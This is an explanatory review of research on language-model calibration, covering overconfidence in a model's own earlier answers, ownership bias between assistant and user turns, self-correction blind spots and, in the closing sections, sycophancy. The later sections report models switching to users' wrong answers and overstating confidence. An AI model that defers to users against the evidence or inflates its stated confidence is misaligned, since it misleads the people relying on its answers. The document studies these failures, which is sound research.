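Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) work out this mistake formally in *Shaking the foundations*. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

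If the model sees the expert open box 1, it is right to predict a prize with certainty. If the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time. Whichever box it picks, the correct probability of a prize is 50%, but the model still predicts one with certainty because the opened box always contained a prize in its training data.

Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the opened box. When the expert chooses, the model should update by Bayes' rule:

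P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / P(a)

When the model chooses, Ortega and colleagues treat the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which means that something other than the usual cause set the value of a:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The factor P(a | θ) disappears because the model's choice did not depend on where the prize was, so the model should learn nothing from the choice itself. It should still learn from the result, since a frog in box 1 means that the prize is in box 2.

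The mistake can persist despite evidence against it. In a longer example, a gambler chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model treats its own choices like the expert's, then each time it chooses a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. A loss should divide those odds by only 3. The model therefore becomes more convinced that a machine is the best every time it plays it, even when it loses.

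Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model learned from its own choices, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it played the same machine 19 times and won only five of the 20 rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run.

For a language model, the hidden variable is what the human author knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". A person who names an author has usually seen the paper, so the model may treat its guess as established and build on it in the rest of its reply.

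Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the context contains the missing information, for example if the user has pasted in the paper's title page. It can be large when the context is ambiguous.

### Whether training on its own output corrects a model

More training on text by people can't remove the mistake, because the model's inference is correct for that text. Douglas and colleagues instead tested training a small model on its own output. In their game, a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. The first ten correct settings are always the same, and the last five change from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the model learned that the lock opens once a player has set the last five switches. When the model played, it could only guess those five, but it still expected the lock to open.

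The researchers then trained the model on its own games, labelled as successes or failures. Its predictions that the lock would open became much better calibrated, with the KL divergence between them and the true probabilities falling from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which the model found the code hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that post-training corrects language models in the same way, because much of it uses the models' own replies, but they did not test this. Post-training could also make the problem worse, because it teaches a model to write like an expert, and text by experts deserves more trust. If the source in the first example were right 99% of the time instead of 90%, reading "A" should raise the model's confidence from 60% to over 99%. A model that mistook its own replies for expert writing would raise its confidence just as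 much, without justification. The theory alone therefore doesn't predict how a post-trained assistant will behave.

### What written reasoning adds

A model's own text can be informative. Suppose a model is 60% sure that 1,147 is prime. It then writes out some divisions and finds that 31 × 37 = 1,147. It should now be almost certain that the number is not prime, even though the only new text it read was its own.

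The objection justifies extra confidence in an answer the model reached by reasoning, but not in one it gave without reasoning. The calculation told the model nothing new about the world, but it drew out a conclusion that followed from what the model already knew. The rule that confidence should stay at 60% assumes that the model has already drawn every conclusion it can from its knowledge, which no real model has. An answer that followed a long calculation therefore deserves extra trust, even if the software has since deleted the calculation.

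A model may also write reasoning that merely defends its first guess. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested for this by comparing the belief a model expressed at the start of its reasoning with the one it expressed at the end. A separate judge model converted both into probabilities. The researchers then fitted a line:

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

If a model reasons as a Bayesian would, its initial belief doesn't predict the direction of the change, so M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a model that starts 20 percentage points more confident in a claim will, on average, move 2 points further towards that claim.

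He and colleagues found that models from several families tended to move further towards what they already believed when they forecast events, judged users' opinions from an online debate forum and predicted which research papers a conference would accept. In forecasting, where the outcomes were known, a stronger tendency to do this was associated with lower accuracy.

Random errors in the judge's rating of the initial belief can't explain these results, because they would push M below zero. Starting cautiously and committing later could push M above zero, but the link with lower accuracy suggests that caution is not the whole explanation. Reasoning can therefore add both real information and unjustified confidence, so a rise in confidence after reasoning has to be compared with the rise in accuracy.

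### An earlier answer shown or hidden

The direct test is to ask a model the same question twice and show it its earlier answer only some of the time. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, using questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. Replacing the earlier answer with "xx" removes it completely, because a language model has only the text in its context. Researchers can't hide earlier choices from people this way, because people remember them.

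The experiment had two turns:

1. The model chose option a or b, and the researchers recorded its confidence from the probabilities of the two letters.
2. The model saw the question again, with its earlier answer either shown or replaced by "xx". A message told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The model then gave a final answer, and the researchers again recorded the probabilities.

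The other model was fictional. Its advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was replaced by "xx", as the first answer sometimes was. The second turn had 36 versions, which combined two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six stated accuracies for the other model. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each version.

Before the experiment, the researchers recalibrated Gemma's probabilities on 40,000 other questions, 75.6% of which it answered correctly. They chose a temperature of 3.3, which brought its expected calibration error to 0.09.

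Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, after controlling for the advice it received. When Gemma could see its first answer and received no advice, it always kept that answer, so its accuracy didn't improve and nothing justified the extra confidence.

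The next table compares each model's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer, who starts with the model's initial confidence and updates on the advice by Bayes' rule. Positive numbers indicate overconfidence and negative numbers indicate underconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
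| None | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Contradicts | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Contradicts | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

With no advice and its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B was almost perfectly calibrated by this measure. The score is weaker evidence of calibration than a low ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel out and the standard of comparison is the model's own initial confidence. The other two models lost confidence when their answers were hidden. But all three were more confident when they could see their answers, by 0.21 to 0.29 when they got no advice.

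OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, behaved similarly. It changed its answer in 18.1% of cases when its earlier answer was visible and in 42.6% when it was hidden. OpenAI does not disclose the model's token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't measure its confidence.

### Too much weight on contradiction

The models also reacted too strongly to advice that contradicted them. When its earlier answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer after contradictory advice, but 1.10 times as much after supportive advice. Suppose a model choosing between A and B is 80% sure of B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. The ideal observer's confidence in B falls to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37%, and the model would switch to A.

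Gemma gave weight even to worthless advice. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a question with two options is no better than a coin toss. Yet when Gemma could not see its earlier answer and such an adviser contradicted that answer, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

When a model can see its earlier answer and receives advice that contradicts it, the two biases have opposite effects. In Gemma 3 27B they almost cancel out, leaving a score of 0.007, so a developer who tested the model only in that situation would conclude that it handled criticism well. In GPT-4o, the reaction to contradiction was much stronger than the effect of seeing the earlier answer.

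### Copying, context and lost uncertainty

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma kept its visible answers by copying them without reconsidering the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying. A visible answer seems to matter most when the model can't easily check it.

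Models might also keep an answer they can see because they trust anything in the context more than what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed the latitudes of 400 of them in the prompt, so that the facts were also in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2% of the time, compared with 33.2% when it couldn't).

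A bare answer also leaves out how sure the model was. "My answer is b" reads the same whether the model gave b a probability of 55% or 99%. A model that has to infer its earlier confidence from those words may overestimate it.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found a similar problem with beliefs about coins. They gave nine open models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, followed by 16 new tosses. They used the change in each model's estimate after the new tosses to calculate how much weight it gave the old results, measured in tosses. The correct weight is 64 in both formats. Across the models, it ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the count. When the models first reasoned and wrote out the count, it ranged from 58 to 67 for both formats.

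Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep an answer but not the evidence behind it, and reassess how much weight to give the answer each time, based on the text they reread. If that also applies to a model's own answers, having the model write "b, 60% sure" instead of "b" might reduce the effect that Kumaran and colleagues found, but the coin experiments did not test this.

### The same answer attributed to another model

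None of these explanations depends on whose answer it is. Kumaran and colleagues' most informative control changed only the attribution of the earlier answer. The second message said that the answer came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy, which made the adviser a third model.

When the prompt called the answer the model's own, the model changed it in 13.1% of cases when it was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the prompt did not call it the model's own, showing the answer had no significant effect, and the model changed it in 33.2% of cases when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

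Only the model's own earlier answer affected its confidence, even though that answer gave it no new information. Another model's answer should have raised its confidence, because it was new information and a model of similar size would probably have been right about three quarters of the time.

The control is also evidence against the simplest version of the theory that models mistake their own output for an outside author's. If they did, naming an outside author should not have changed the effect. The theory could still be right if the model assumes that its own turns contain expert answers but that "another model" of unknown accuracy deserves little trust. Kumaran and colleagues instead conclude that models have a drive to be consistent with themselves.

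The researchers report only how often answers changed in this control, so it doesn't show how confidence changed. The new wording also didn't just attribute the earlier answer to another model. It said that model's accuracy was unknown, while the adviser's accuracy was stated, and this contrast may itself have made the earlier answer easier to dismiss.

### The same counterargument attributed to the model itself

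If models defer to their own earlier words, telling a model that it wrote an argument against its current answer should make it more likely to switch. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,052 exam questions from 57 subjects.

The researchers first instructed each of seven models to write arguments for the wrong options, from one to ten sentences long. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of its arguments for a wrong option and asked again. One version of the prompt didn't name an author, while the other added that the reasoning "was produced by you in a separate earlier session". The table shows how often the models gave up their correct answers.

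| Model | No author named | Attributed to the model itself | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 2.9 |
| Average | 48.7% | 55.7% | 7.1 |

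(Some differences don't match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

Every model switched more often when the prompt said the model itself had written the argument. The effect was largest in the two smaller Qwen models. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always switched anyway, so its rate had almost no room to increase.

The model had written the arguments in both versions, and they were identical, so the difference comes from the attribution. Who actually wrote the arguments mattered less on average. When the researchers used ten-sentence arguments by other models, again without naming an author, the models switched 48.6% of the time, compared with 50.2% for their own. The effect varied by model. Qwen3.5 4B switched 10 points less often for other models' arguments than for its own, while Llama 3.3 70B switched 4 points more often.

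### Whether deference to one's own word explains both results

Attributing an answer to the model made it keep that answer in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, whereas Nikeghbal and colleagues found that a model abandoned its answer when an argument was attributed to it. Both results follow if a model gives extra weight to text that the prompt attributes to it, which is how Nikeghbal and colleagues interpret their own result.

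However, their experiment never attributes the argument to another model, so it can't rule out that naming any author makes an argument more persuasive than leaving it anonymous. Kumaran and colleagues' control suggests that naming an author doesn't have this effect for answers given without an argument, but it used different models and a different task.

Switching may also be partly reasonable. According to the prompt, the model had supported another option in an earlier session, which suggests that its answers to this question vary. Answers that vary between samples are less likely to be correct, so the model should become less confident. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning, so an argument from an earlier session might seem more carefully considered than the answer the model had just given. The model wasn't told that the researchers had instructed it to write that argument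 in defense of a wrong option.

A simpler explanation for both results is that the model may be predicting consistent text without being any surer of the facts. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the letter after "My final answer is:". People who have just answered b usually say b again, so a good predictor of text will give b a high probability even if it still puts the chance that b is correct at only 60%. This could also explain why the effect disappeared in the control, where somebody else gave the first answer. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, the model appears to have given a different answer in a supposed earlier session, so staying consistent with that session would make it less likely to stick to its current answer.

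The rise of 0.21 may therefore partly measure the model's tendency to repeat itself. To separate this from its confidence that the answer is correct, researchers could ask for P(True) instead of a second answer, and attribute the same text to the model, to another model or to nobody. This distinction matters less to users, who see an overconfident assistant in either case.

Any common tendency would also have to vary greatly between models. Gemma 3 12B was strongly affected by seeing its own answer, while Gemma 4 26B switched only 0.9 points more often when the prompt attributed an argument to it. The effect of attribution may also depend on how the prompt conveys it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models' ratings of a text shifted much more when the conversation implied that they had written it than when the prompt stated it explicitly. Kumaran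 and colleagues did both, since they placed the answer in the model's own turn and had the user call it "your original answer". Nikeghbal and colleagues only stated that the model had written the argument, which may be why attribution had little effect on some of the models they tested.

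## Answers in the assistant's turn and answers in the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models are more confident that an answer is correct when it is in the assistant's turn than when the same answer is in a user's message. They call this "ownership bias".

### How the same answer can go in either turn

A chat template marks where each turn begins, and a developer can put any text in either turn. To find out how confident a model is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a developer can put the question in a user message, "Sydney" in the assistant's turn, and "How confident are you that your answer is correct?" in another user message. Alternatively, the developer can put all three in a single user message.

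Researchers can also give a post-trained model plain text without the template, as they would a base model, to separate the effects of the template from those of post-training. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) used this method to study how eight small open models describe themselves. Post-training and the template each made disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" more common. They appeared in 12% of the base models' replies, 36% of the post-trained models' replies without the template and 53% with it.

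### Harm from post-training and from the template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the same three-way comparison for calibration. They gave six open models four-option exam questions from 57 subjects and recorded the probability of each option's letter. The table shows the ECE over all four options.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
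| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template added 2.7. Accuracy also improved, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template.

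The 2.7 points may not all come from the template, because the wording of the prompt changed too. The plain prompt began "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the chat prompt included an instruction to answer the question. Wording doesn't explain the 13.1 points, since the base and post-trained models received the same plain text.

Post-training also worsened calibration more than the template did when the researchers asked the models how confident they were. It raised the average ECE by 18 points for P(True), 16 for percentages and 11 for phrases such as "somewhat high". The template added 2, 6 and 5 points respectively, but it improved P(True) calibration in three of the six models.

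### The effect of moving the answer

For the main experiment, the researchers used only the post-trained models with their templates. They placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, then in the user's turn, and asked for the model's confidence each time. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was for options in the assistant's turn.

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
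|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Every difference is positive. The ECE was also higher in the assistant's turn in every case, by an average of 9.8 points for P(True), 17.9 for percentages and 26.1 for phrases. The seven phrases are about 17 points apart, so the average difference for phrases is about one and a half steps on the scale.

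The size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) rose by 11 points, but its percentages and phrases hardly changed, and the differences in their ECE were not statistically significant. Qwen3 30B had the smallest change in P(True) and the largest in both percentages and phrases.

The percentages and phrases are also not always what a user would have seen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues chose the reply whose log probability increased most when the question was included. They did this to correct a bias towards short replies, but it also discounts percentages that a model tends to give whatever the question is.

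OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same effect on the exam questions. Its confidence was 7.6 points higher in the assistant's turn for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases, and its ECE was 7.7, 8.7 and 11.3 points higher. The six open models also showed the effect on three tasks where the prompt contained one proposed answer and no list of options:

| Task | Rise in confidence: P(True) | Percentage | Phrase | Rise in ECE: P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
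|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Exam questions without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 6.3 | 14.8 | 18.1 |

These averages combine very different results for individual models. On the maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) was 36.6 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, while Gemma 3 27B's was only 2.2 points higher.

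### Asking about the answer as if the user had given it

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. A developer lets the model answer normally, copies its answer into a user message and asks for its confidence there. The table compares the average ECE on the exam questions with that of the base models.

| Setting | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
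| Post-trained, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Post-trained, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer removed about half of the calibration gap between post-trained and base models for P(True), and most of it for percentages. For phrases, post-trained models became better calibrated than base models. But an ECE of 0.43 is still very poor, so this remedy isn't enough to make a model's percentages trustworthy.

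*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports severe overconfidence in five models. On newly generated reasoning problems, the models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percentage points. People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but overestimated their accuracy by only 4 points.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a related method for checking longer work, in which a model reviews its output in a fresh session. This changes the role and also removes the conversation that produced the work.

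### Whether lower confidence means better judgement

On the exam questions, one option in four is correct, so a calibrated model's confidence in the four options should add up to about 100%. The totals were 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% in the user's turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Because the models are so overconfident, almost anything that lowers their confidence will improve their ECE.

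Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to the correct option and 50% to each wrong one. Its ECE is 0.40 and its Brier score is 0.19. If it lowers every confidence by 20 points, its ECE falls to 0.30 and its Brier score to 0.09. But it is no better at telling right options from wrong ones, since its AUROC is 1 both times, and it is less confident in the correct answer.

A model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. With answers in the user's turn, the six models' Brier scores averaged 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases were better than this uninformative guess, and only slightly.

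Moving the answer to the user's turn seems to do more than lower confidence uniformly. Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) fell by an average of 11 points after the move, and its Brier score fell from 0.183 to 0.116. Subtracting 11 points from every confidence could have lowered the score by at most 0.013. The two Qwen models' phrases had Brier scores of about 0.06 in the user's turn, which they could reach only by separating right options from wrong ones well.

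Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether the models also judged the answers better. Khullar and colleagues measured AUROC for models rating their own code. It was 0.99 when the code was in a user's message and 0.92 when it was in an earlier assistant turn, so changing the role can improve discrimination.

This objection weakens the case for the remedy more than the case for a role effect, because the same answer received more confidence in the assistant's turn than in the user's, regardless of the ECE.

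### Whether the answers were the models' own

The main experiment used all four options, so the average rise in confidence mostly reflects options the model would have rejected. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the clearest effect in a group of wrong answers that received almost no confidence in the user's turn but up to 60% in the assistant's turn.

The effect could be smaller for the answers that users see. Suppose moving an answer to the assistant's turn raises a model's confidence in its preferred option from 85% to 95%, and in each of the other three options from 10% to 30%. The average rise across all four options is 17.5 points, but the rise for the preferred option, the only one the user would see, is 10 points.

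The design also doesn't show what happens when the model wrote the answer itself. The researchers' explanation is that a model is confident in an answer in its own turn because it would not have given the answer otherwise. This could apply to inserted answers too, since the model has no record of whether it wrote them.

Khullar and colleagues found that the effect of role on models' ratings was strongest for work the model had actually written, and often weak or absent for other work. Inserted answers could therefore understate the effect. Their results with inserted text were also less consistent. When rating how harmful an answer was, seven of ten models were harsher on average when the text was presented as their own, and Gemma 3 27B was the harshest. That model showed a strong ownership bias in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, so a bias in judging correctness may not carry over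 to judging harm.

The tests without options may avoid this problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the answers as self-generated but give few details of how they collected them. These tests also avoid the fixed proportion of one correct answer in four. But they use the same wording as the main experiment, and they don't rule out that the ECE improved only because the models became less confident.

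### Differences in wording

The requests for percentages and phrases used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the word "your" could explain some of the difference.

Evidence on the effect of such wording is mixed. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models gave up correct answers more often when told in the prompt that they had written the opposing argument. But in Khullar and colleagues' tests, stating who had written a piece of code typically changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

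The user's message also introduced the question as a "multiple-choice question (with answer)", which sounds like an answer key. This difference probably works against the finding, since if anything it should make the model more confident in the answer.

The wording matters less for using the remedy than for explaining the effect, because a developer can copy the whole prompt. Researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the turn by asking about "your answer" and "the answer" in both turns.

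### The same error in either turn

The closest independent evidence comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), a study of whether models correct mistakes. Tsui inserted the same error in either the user's message or the assistant's turn and let the model continue. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted text is "The answer is 3." Llama replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended the turn without correcting it when the error was in its own turn.

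Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the proportion of its accuracy that it loses when an error is in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn and 20% of the time when it is in the assistant's has a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The errors ranged from trivial arithmetic slips to real mistakes in model-written maths solutions.

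These prompts didn't switch between "your" and "the", as the prompts for percentages and phrases did, so that wording can't explain the result. Tsui also shifted the activations of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, towards the pattern for text in the user's turn. This generally made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn, even though the prompt stayed the same.

But a model can fail to correct an error without being confident in it. It wasn't asked to check the answer, and it may stop because it has just finished a sentence. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes much of the problem to post-training data, which usually contains polished replies and few examples of writers noticing their mistakes. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, so a role effect measured without reasoning may not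 apply to them.

The effect was also much smaller for errors the models had actually made. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Changing the role only helps a model use knowledge it already has.

### Why sycophancy seems to predict the opposite

Sycophancy is the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that if sycophancy were the main influence on confidence, models would be more confident in answers from users. They found that models were less confident in those answers. But the user's message in their experiment contains only a question, an answer and a request to rate it, so the user expresses no opinion for the model to agree with.

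When users do state an opinion, models move towards it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for the probability of outcomes such as the result of a negotiation. In some prompts an unnamed person predicted the outcome, and in others the user made the same prediction. *BASIL* found evidence that models raise their probabilities more when the prediction comes from the user.

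Current models still switch to the user's answer, but at very different rates. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models on exam questions where the user endorsed an answer different from the model's. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the user's answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 switched 21% of the time. When a more credible source, such as a textbook, endorsed the answer, the rates were 98% and 27%. The user was right in half of the cases, so some of this switching was useful.

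Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader would see their answer. This hardly changed how far the models followed the user, which suggests that they weren't just trying to please. The researchers instead see sycophancy as giving too much weight to a user's claim as evidence. On that view, the two findings are compatible, because a user who says "I think it's Sydney" gives the model weak evidence for Sydney, while a user who asks it to rate the answer "Sydney" gives it almost none.

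The difference matters when using the remedy, because presenting the answer as the user's belief could replace one bias with another. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of stating an opinion on 14 open models, using about 42,000 factual questions. The opinions swayed every model, though those that began "I am not very sure" had the least effect. Models followed an answer attributed to ChatGPT less readily than one attributed to an expert.

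On the hardest questions, users' opinions also made models more confident in their answers. The average log probability of the replies rose by 0.076 when the opinion was right and by 0.062 when it was wrong, so the extra confidence was a poor indicator of whether the user was right. On the easiest questions, confidence barely changed.

A model's confidence can still be useful when a user suggests an answer. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) recalibrated models' confidence and then compared Brier scores with and without suggestions. The scores were usually better with suggestions, especially when the suggestions were all right or all wrong. This may be because models that follow such suggestions are almost always right or almost always wrong, so their correctness is easier to predict.

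The most persuasive wording in Seo and colleagues' experiment, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", combines sycophancy with ownership because it attributes the opinion to both the user and the model. When the opinion was wrong, this wording lowered average accuracy by 29 percentage points. The next most persuasive wording, which attributed the opinion to an expert, lowered it by 16. Seo and colleagues caution that the models may have treated the question as a request to continue a scenario in which the answer was already settled.
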